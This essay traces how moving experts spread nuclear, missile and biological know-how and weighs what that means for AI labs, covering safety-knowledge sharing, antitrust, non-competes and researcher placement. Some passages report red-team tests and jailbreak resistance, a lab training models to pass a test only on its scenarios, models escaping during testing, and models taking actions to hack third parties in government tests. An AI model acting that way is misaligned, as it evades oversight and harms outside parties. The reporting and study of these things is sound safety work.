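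It is harder to say how long they would have taken without him. They had mostly stopped looking, so it might have taken a long time. But other Western scientists, such as Wilhelm Groth in Bonn, were working on their own centrifuges, and the missing solutions were clever rather than revolutionary. A delay of a few years seems more likely than one of decades.

Some of the knowledge Zippe brought with him may also have been other people's work. A Soviet engineer named Sinjov later accused him of taking the credit, and said the German design had been impractical until Sinjov's own team refined it. Zippe said that he and Soviet colleagues spent two more years experimenting together in Leningrad. In either case, part of what Zippe knew came from the experience of dozens of colleagues who never left.

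The United States realised in 1960 that the centrifuge could help other countries build bombs. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, a study by the contractor Union Carbide concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small enrichment plant in secret. American officials classified the work at home and asked their allies to do the same. West Germany agreed, but officials leaked the negotiations to the press, and the resulting front-page story in the New York Times made the technology better known around the world (Burr, 2015). By then Zippe had written unclassified progress reports in Virginia.

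### A. Q. Khan and Pakistan

The British, Dutch and German companies that founded the enrichment firm Urenco in 1971 developed the centrifuge into a commercial technology, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of their Dutch subcontractors from 1972. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with stolen designs, some practical experience and knowledge of which companies sold the parts.

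Pakistan had already decided to seek a bomb, and its atomic energy commission had foreign-trained engineers who had begun to study enrichment. Khan brought them designs for a proven enrichment method, and his knowledge of suppliers may have been just as valuable. Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years. Historians disagree about how much he contributed, partly because he and his rivals at the commission both claimed the credit, and they have no accepted estimate of how much time he saved.

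Pakistan's experience shows that a document is of little use by itself. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete design for a bomb that China had already tested. Pakistan still needed several years to master it. MacKenzie reports one official's remark that a "cookbook design" doesn't mean you can make a cake on the first try. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, thinks the design had minimal effect on Pakistan's speed.

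Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran took many years to build a working enrichment programme. Libya paid for what was meant to be a complete system but had not got it working when it gave up the project in 2003. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Iran and Libya got different results mostly because of the people they already had.

### German and Chinese rocket engineers

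The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the engineers who had built Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The Americans got the best-known ones, including Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues. In October 1946, the Soviet Union deported several thousand German specialists to the USSR, including a group of rocket engineers under Helmut Gröttrup.

The United States and the Soviet Union had their own rocket engineers, but neither country had built anything like the V-2. By 1948, Soviet engineers were flying their own copy, built with German help. After that, they kept the Germans apart on an island, asking them for studies but giving them little to build. Nearly all the Germans had gone home by the mid-1950s. Sergei Korolev's team then tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used it to launch the first satellite in October.

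Von Braun's group in the United States had far more authority than the Germans in the Soviet Union. It developed missiles for the US Army, launched the first American satellite in January 1958 and later led the development of the Saturn V Moon rocket. But the first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, came mainly from a separate team at the company Convair. The Germans probably saved both countries some years early on by teaching them what had already worked, but nobody has a reliable figure. Although the United States had the stronger group of Germans, the Soviet Union launched a satellite first. Korolev's Soviet project had a higher priority than von Braun's satellite, which the American government had held back in favour of a rival design.

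American officials regretted Qian Xuesen's move more than any other. Qian was born in China, studied in the United States from 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government took away his security clearance because it suspected he was a communist, then stopped him from leaving the country. It let him go to China in 1955, after talks that also concerned American prisoners. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

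In 1956 Qian took charge of China's new missile research institute. He brought a broad understanding of how to organise a research programme, and the standing to persuade China's leaders to pay for one. He couldn't have brought current American secrets, because he had lost access to them five years earlier. China already had other scientists who had trained abroad, and the Soviet Union soon supplied sample missiles and instructors. In 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

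Qian more plausibly advanced China's missiles and bombs by a few years than by the twenty that Chinese accounts often claim. The whole effort took eleven years from his return, so if he had saved twenty, China would have needed about thirty without him, even with Soviet missiles to copy. The Soviet experts who came to help with the bomb itself were less useful because they kept silent, whether by order or by habit. MacKenzie quotes their Chinese hosts, who remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

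### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Every later country in the table took longer than the first, even though all of them knew a bomb was possible and some had plans. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) explain this by the need to acquire tacit knowledge. They conclude that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to build them. Anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it, even with the documents.

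In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because the practical engineering had turned out to be so hard. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed embarrassingly. In the late 1980s American designers said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design and given up.

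There are good objections to each of these points, and MacKenzie raises most of them himself. Livermore failed partly because it had chosen to try something new. The designers were speaking while a ban on nuclear tests was under discussion, and many opposed it, so they had a reason to stress how much they depended on experience. Foreign programmes also seem to have succeeded at their first test, which is evidence against the view that newcomers lack essential skills. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb made that step faster than it had.

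A secret American experiment in the 1960s also counts against the theory, at least for design on paper. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information alone. Experts judged their design credible. But the physicists didn't have to build it, and the British and Soviet teams had most of their trouble with building.

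In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He estimates, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could do what once took an enormous plant. If he is right, stopping another Khan would have delayed the spread of centrifuges but not prevented it.

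Kemp still thinks skill matters. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that states have to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. Iraq had computers, imported equipment and a thorough collection of published research, but MacKenzie reports that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. The two sides therefore agree more about the hardest cases than the titles of their papers suggest.

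Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the strongest case that tacit knowledge matters in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with people who had worked on biological weapons. She finds that programmes with money, equipment and documents repeatedly fell short because they couldn't build up and pass on practical skill. Iraq's programme had poor results, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its biological attacks despite having ample funds and trained scientists. Even inside the Soviet Union, a site that received both instructions and experienced staff from other sites needed years to get the same results. She puts much of the blame on management and on secrecy that kept departments from talking to and learning from each other.

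Biology is probably harder to transfer than engineering because living material varies from batch to batch. Experts who move matter most while a technology is new, because technologies become easier to reproduce as they age. Dennis describes how a common method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone could buy. Kemp says centrifuges also became easier to build, because the necessary tools were state of the art in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1980s. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it, which fits nearly all the nuclear cases.

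### Paying scientists to stay after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income. According to the Arms Control Association, Western governments feared that some would sell their skills, above all to Iran and North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* recounts how Russia later decided to withdraw. Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

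The fear that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad had some basis. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, repeats his story and cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological programme had emigrated. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

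Yet the exodus of experts never seems to have happened. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. (Schweitzer had been the centre's first director, so he had an interest in its success.) *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, discusses where new nuclear states found their workforce, if not among unemployed Soviet designers. One answer is that they trained their own. Parrish and Robinson (2000) noted that the worry had shifted from Russians emigrating to foreigners coming to Russia to study. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

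A few weapons scientists did take their expertise abroad. According to Dennis, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers one specialised technique. A programme that keeps 99% of experts at home can still fail if the country recruiting them needs only one.

For years there was no evidence that Western grants to Russian scientists worked, as Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber complained in PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* They then surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, citing a lecture by Ball, reports that 21% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among scientists with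 a Western grant and 25% among those without one.

Half of the sample had received Western grants, so the 12% and 25% figures would average 18.5%, not 21%. Perhaps the researchers deliberately included a larger share of grant holders than the population had, then corrected for it. With about 300 people in each group, the gap between 12% and 25% is too large to be due to chance.

It is less certain that the grants caused this difference. Scientists who win Western grants may already have better prospects and more friends in the West, and those willing to work for North Korea may not apply. Including rejected applicants in the comparison group helps a little, but they were only 12% of the sample. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists whom governments feared most. Past work on weapons made no difference to respondents'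 answers, which suggests that the results might hold for those scientists too. The American programme being evaluated funded the survey.

Saying one would consider moving is also very different from moving. If one in five scientists had actually moved, people would have noticed. Grants to scientists whose salaries had collapsed were probably a cheap way to reduce the risk, even if the true effect was half what the survey found.

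### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The closest parallel between the weapons cases and the AI labs is that how much an expert helps depends on the employer. Britain, the Soviet Union and China could use what experts told them, but Libya couldn't. Samsung's success with engineers from Silicon Valley fits the same pattern. A frontier researcher should therefore speed up a well-funded lab with good engineers much more than a lab that has little besides money.

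News that something works can also spread without anyone moving. Before 1952, many people in France thought that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb, but Britain's test that year changed their minds. ChatGPT showed in 2022 that chatbots could succeed, and OpenAI's o1 later did the same for reasoning models. Once a success is public, someone who moves can no longer bring the most valuable information, which is that the effort is worth making.

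The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is access to materials. The site that produced plutonium for the first American bombs needed up to 45,000 construction workers, and even the best designer can't do much for a country without nuclear material. An AI spin-out can rent computing power within weeks if investors trust its founders. Experts who move are more dangerous in AI because the other things they need are easier to get. The comparison works better for Chinese labs, since American export controls make it hard for them to buy the best chips. A researcher who joins a lab that can't get enough chips is in a position closer to that of Khariton's designers, who had the plans but had to wait for the plutonium.

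AI know-how also turns into tools faster. The centrifuges Kemp describes took two or three decades to become easy to build, but a lab can already download a working language model and other people's code for training one. MacKenzie's cases of slow transfer are therefore a guide only to the newest methods.

States and companies also have different incentives. Kemp points out that most countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, including Italy and Sweden, which both developed centrifuges. They valued good relations with other countries more than a bomb they might never need. A company that can build a frontier model has strong commercial reasons to build and sell it, so it would be a mistake to expect the same restraint from AI labs. However, the American labs all answer to one government, which could make rules for all of them at once. No authority stood above the United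 States and the Soviet Union, though the two did eventually share some nuclear safeguards.

Secrecy was much stricter in weapons work than it is in AI labs. Fuchs went to prison for telling the Soviet Union what he knew, while an AI researcher can legally take her judgement to a competitor, and the press may praise her for it. Stricter secrecy in AI labs would slow the spread of capability somewhat. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, it would also slow the labs' own research and could keep safety staff from learning what their colleagues had found.

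Weapons scientists rarely changed jobs in the ordinary sense. Zippe was a prisoner, Soviet soldiers deported Gröttrup, and Qian spent five years cut off from his field before he left. Their knowledge was often out of date by the time they could use it, and their hosts often didn't trust them. AI researchers can start at a rival within weeks, in a senior post, and some return a year later with what they learned there, so the weapons cases probably understate how fast capability can spread between labs. They also overstate what a typical mover achieves, because historians write about Zippe and Khan and rarely about the specialists who moved and made no difference.

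It would also be much harder to pay AI researchers to stay where they are, because no government programme could outbid a company that offers a researcher hundreds of millions of dollars. In the 1990s, a modest grant could keep a Russian physicist at home because the alternative was selling goods at a market.

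## Can safety knowledge be shared without sharing capability?

When a safety researcher changes labs, she also brings her knowledge of how to build better models. If labs could share the safety knowledge separately, it could spread without anyone changing jobs. The United States faced a similar problem when it wanted to make its rivals' nuclear weapons safer without making them more effective. It could share a simple safety device fairly freely, but a complicated one was hard to explain without also explaining the weapon. AI labs now share some test results and warnings, but less of the skill behind them, partly because American law makes hiring a rival's researcher less risky than making an agreement with the rival.

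### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. Two years later President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the American weapons there. They keep a weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. The early ones were little more than combination locks. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes and sit so deep inside it that a thief would have to rebuild the warhead to bypass them.

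The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could start a war neither government had chosen. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the United States could share the basic designs because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

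France got more help. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed in *The Covert French Connection* (1989) that the United States had secretly assisted the French nuclear programme since the early 1970s. American law restricted the sharing of weapon designs, so French scientists described what they planned to do and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance", as officials called it, let the Americans help without handing over a design, but it still passed on some capability. A researcher who tells her new lab which ideas have already failed gives it the same kind of help.

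The United States was more hesitant with Pakistan. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan its locks but decided against it, as Sanger and Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007. Officials worried about the law and about how much the Pakistanis would learn about American warheads. Pakistan feared that the locks might hide a switch that would let the Americans disable its bombs. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on things like helicopters, night-vision goggles and training for guards, which protect a bomb without revealing how to build one.

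The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains this pattern in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China and Russia in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001. If a safety technology is simple, a government can share it just by describing it. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both sides have to work together for a long time. Each side then risks exposing secrets, so they will only do this if they trust each other. American and Russian laboratories built that trust in the 1990s and spent years improving the protection of Russian nuclear material. Similar contacts with Chinese laboratories ended after American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs.

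Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust from the other differences between these countries. Russia in the 1990s was also poor and no longer an enemy, and the Americans were paying. But Ding's argument fits what happened with the locks, which became harder to share as they became more sophisticated. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China on AI and talk about risk management and incident reports instead. That would leak little, but it would also leave out the tacit safety knowledge that a careless lab is most likely to lack.

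### Sharing between AI labs

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop, is more optimistic. It treats safety and performance as "two different research streams", so that labs can share safety research and keep performance research secret. RLHF, which serves both, is an obvious counterexample. How well the two can be separated depends on what the labs share and how.

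Publishing safety research is the easiest way to share safety knowledge without sharing capability. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. A rival that downloads Petri learns very little about how to train a stronger model. But it could train its model to behave well only in Petri's situations, which would make the test less useful to everyone. The blog also has work on filtering dangerous material out of training data. This is closer to capability, because a lab that gets better at sorting its data can also use that skill to pick out the data that make a model smarter.

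Labs can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface, with some external safeguards relaxed. The Claude models followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they were weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models against some attempts to get around their training. They declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented facts. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse.

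Very little capability leaked in this exercise, since neither company saw the other's code, training data or unreleased models. The main risk was that one lab would train on the other's outputs, which anyone with an account could have tried. The two companies had reason to be wary. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same August because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models.

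But outsiders who use only the public interface will miss a lot. OpenAI's testers wrote some of their trick conversations to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, then replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, but an attacker who knew Claude equally well might have found different weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that its "deep familiarity" with its own models made a fair comparison difficult. Testing public models also comes too late to prevent harm before release, such as a model escaping during internal testing.

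The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, handles information that is too sensitive to publish. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to share certain warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what they cover:

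- flaws in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. A rule like this works well for a list of dangerous prompts, which has little other use, but less well for news of a rival's capabilities. A member that hears a competitor's model can now find serious software flaws unaided learns that this capability is worth pursuing. One of the permitted uses, generating training data to fix safety gaps, is itself close to capability work.

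The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of successful attacks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped make their models safer. It gives no figures, and an industry body has an incentive to report that its own scheme works. xAI and the smaller start-ups, which most need the help, are not members.

A secondment, in which an employee spends some months at another organisation, can also convey tacit knowledge, as long visits did between the laser laboratories Collins studied. Government institutes that test AI are a natural destination because they don't build frontier models. So far the best-known moves to these institutes have been ordinary hires. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind and became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and in 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at its American counterpart.

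Capability can leak when a secondee returns to her lab. Someone who has spent six months testing unreleased models from four labs, including her own, knows a good deal about the other three. An institute can restrict which models a secondee sees, but then she learns less about testing. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment in response to the same difficulty.

Closer contact might still prevent accidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models took 19 actions aimed at hacking third parties during British government tests. In similar incidents at Irregular, a company that tests models for the labs, the two sides hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access, according to Axios's source. People who had worked on both sides would probably have noticed the misunderstanding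 sooner.

Incident reports describe what went wrong, so they can warn other labs without explaining how to train a model. The main capability information they reveal is what a model was able to do. A report that agents broke into Hugging Face warns some readers but advertises the capability to others. Companies also worry that sharing reports will lead to lawsuits and embarrassment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if telling other labs about a near miss creates a duty to report it to a regulator. This prediction is probably correct, though it also suits companies that would rather not report.

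California's SB 53 already requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, once a year from 2027, so a rival lab could wait months for a warning that leaves out the useful details.

### The antitrust worry

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as a pact to produce less, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Safety has been a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Two labs that tell each other about a flaw in their models are probably within the law, but they may break it if they agree to hold back their next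 models for three more months of testing.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this uncertainty also discourages harmless cooperation. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model can't simply call her counterpart there, because the company's lawyers first have to review the contact. Official ways to get approval often take months. (The article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised on a bill to fix the problem and supports it.)

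Antitrust worries can even hinder efforts to stop capability from spreading. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had been cautious about discussing how to recognise distillation (copying a model through its outputs) and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

The government has made antitrust law less clear. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and did not ask for views on a replacement until February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. In July 2026, four members of Congress from both parties introduced the bill that the Law Reform Institute supports. The bill would protect companies that share information or jointly delay a model to address any of six kinds of security risk. Companies would have to prove that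 they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay.

In September, senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The debate over whether the labs need special protection at all continued in mid-November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

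Private plaintiffs can also sue, whatever regulators think. On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the four companies behind them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Dario Amodei's essay six days earlier, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Calling a few public statements an agreement seems a stretch, but even a weak case is expensive to defend, and it will make a lab's lawyers more wary of joint precautions.

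Some doubt that antitrust is the real obstacle. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Even Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum and the 2025 tests suggest that labs can do a fair amount under existing law when they want to. Antitrust law gives them a much better excuse for not agreeing to delay a release than for withholding information about a flaw.

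Antitrust law also forbids labs from agreeing not to hire each other's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements in the 2000s, and in 2015 they settled a class action by their employees for $415 million. So a lab that wants to keep its researchers has to rely on its own contracts with them.

### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after she leaves. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 it has declared them void even if the employee signed in another state. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so their researchers can usually leave one for the other without a waiting period. Rules vary in other states. The FTC tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the ban, and the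 FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind kept some departing staff, especially those who had worked on Gemini, out of the industry for months, and some senior researchers for a year. It kept paying them during this "garden leave". Google called the terms standard. In November 2025, the British government asked for views on options for restricting non-competes, including a full ban.

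Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that AI methods improve fast enough to halve the computing power needed for the same result every eight months. At that rate, a lab needs only about 35% as much after a year. By then, much of what a researcher knew on her last day will be out of date, or her new employer will have found it out without her. A year of paid leave therefore probably does more to limit capability diffusion than a confidentiality clause, which can't stop her from using her judgement. However, paid leave didn't stop DeepMind's staff from leaving for its main rivals.

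*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) provides some evidence on whether bans on non-competes make people move more. It used a monthly government survey to follow college-educated men in the computer industry from 1994 to 2001. On average, 1.95% changed employers within the industry each month. Working in Silicon Valley raised that rate by about 0.8 percentage points. Over a year, that is roughly the difference between a 21% and a 28% chance of moving at least once.

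Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed jobs often, which suggests that the law mattered, not just Silicon Valley's culture. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than workers in other states, although the ban covered them too. Fallick and colleagues think job-hopping is particularly valuable in computing, where many firms try different designs and people can move to whichever firm has the best one. Their comparison can't rule out other differences between California's computer industry and those of other states.

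Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found a better test in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*. When Michigan replaced its antitrust laws in 1985, it also repealed an old ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, so employers and inventors probably hadn't prepared for the change. Marx and colleagues used patents to track when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Relative to inventors in those states, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The drop was larger for inventors whose skills were specific to their firm or who worked in a narrow field.

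This is good evidence that non-competes reduce movement, though patents only show a move if the inventor files for one at both firms. The average effect is also rather small, since about 92 of every 100 inventors who would have moved still did. The effect on frontier researchers might be larger because they are specialists, but they also receive much larger offers than most inventors in 1980s Michigan did.

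Non-competes can also change where people go. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that after the change in Michigan, inventors, especially the most productive ones, became more likely to leave for states that didn't enforce non-competes. Critics quoted by TechRepublic similarly fear that DeepMind's rules push researchers abroad. If Britain acts alone to slow movement between its labs and some of its best researchers leave for California as a result, it will have done little to slow the race and may mainly have changed who benefits from researchers moving.

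### Trade-secret suits

Even where non-competes are void, a company can sue over stolen trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to obtain its source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). In March she refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, which OpenAI had called an attempt to "bully" former employees (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

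xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one senior engineer, Xuechen Li, and lost again on 15 June. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. She dismissed the case for good and said it would be "futile" to continue, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's separate suit against Li is about his own conduct, so the ruling for OpenAI doesn't settle it.

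For labs in California, this comes close to legal permission for the kind of knowledge transfer that matters most. An engineer can't take files, and her new employer can't ask her to, but it can ask what she worked on and use her judgement. If her old lab wants to tell the same company about a safety flaw, it may need to consult a lawyer first. The law restricts job moves least, even though they are the channel in which safety and capability are hardest to separate.

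### Safety staff and people who want to speak out

Non-competes usually depend on who the new employer is, and seldom on what the employee will do there. A DeepMind researcher who tested Gemini for dangerous behaviour may have to wait as long to join a rival as one who made Gemini smarter. That blocks the hopeful route, in which a tester from a careful lab teaches a careless lab. But METR or a government institute doesn't compete with DeepMind, so a non-compete should be less of an obstacle to moving there. In a 2011 study of engineers, Marx found that people bound by non-competes often left their technical field to avoid a lawsuit. AI researchers could make a similar detour to an independent evaluator.

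Delay may also reduce the value of safety knowledge less than that of capability knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge of training methods loses half its value every eight months, and a tester's judgement loses half every three years. A year of paid leave then removes about 65% of the training knowledge's value but only about 20% of the judgement's. A careless lab that hires the tester after the leave still gets most of the benefit. But the delay matters a great deal if the dangerous models arrive during that year.

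A lab could exempt people who move to safety jobs if they do no capability work for the first year. This condition would be hard to enforce. Irving was a safety researcher, but the memo he took to DeepMind was about scaling. The exemption would make the most sense for testers who never worked on training, and for moves to labs that are far behind on safety and have the most to learn.

People who want to warn the public face different obstacles. Someone on paid leave is normally still an employee, so she owes her employer loyalty as well as confidentiality, and risks her salary if she criticises the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the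 requirement and released former employees from it.

The law now gives whistleblowers some protection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. In Britain, a confidentiality clause can't stop a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. But these laws mostly help people who report through official channels. A researcher who tells a newspaper that her lab is cutting corners, without proof of a specific danger, still takes a considerable risk. Her employer can often claim that the details that would make her warning convincing are confidential, so she may also face a trade-secret suit, which adds to the risk even if it fails.

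## Should safety researchers gather in one lab, spread out or leave?

A safety researcher at a frontier lab can usually find work at a rival, a government institute or a non-profit. Where she does the most good depends on how much a few cautious people can change a company, and people with years in the field disagree about that. Several researchers quit publicly in the autumn of 2026, so readers can now check some of the arguments against events.

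### Anthropic or Google DeepMind?

Mark Xu, in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, argues that more safety researchers should consider Google DeepMind. Google has the staff and the computers to build the most capable models, and if it does, its safety team will matter a great deal. Anthropic rents its computers, so it could be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon started its own frontier lab and kept the chips for itself. Xu also suspects that researchers are biased toward Anthropic because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for them to work, which may draw them away from where they would be most useful. He had heard that many join Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence.

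DeepMind hasn't clearly taken the lead since Xu wrote this, and Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race by September 2026. That weakens Xu's first point for now, but the leader has changed before.

One commenter replied that safety researchers gain from working together because they learn from strong colleagues and get better feedback. The tenth good researcher in a building may therefore make the other nine more productive. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power than DeepMind does, and thought a newcomer could influence Anthropic more easily because DeepMind is much larger and more bureaucratic.

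A commenter named Ray, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence Anthropic and DeepMind, expects a lab to follow its incentives, whatever its official procedures, unless its culture passes a certain threshold. He judged that Anthropic was still below the threshold but might reach it, and that DeepMind was too big and had too few like-minded people to do so. He thought it would be good for the world to have at least one lab above the threshold, though he found it hard to say why.

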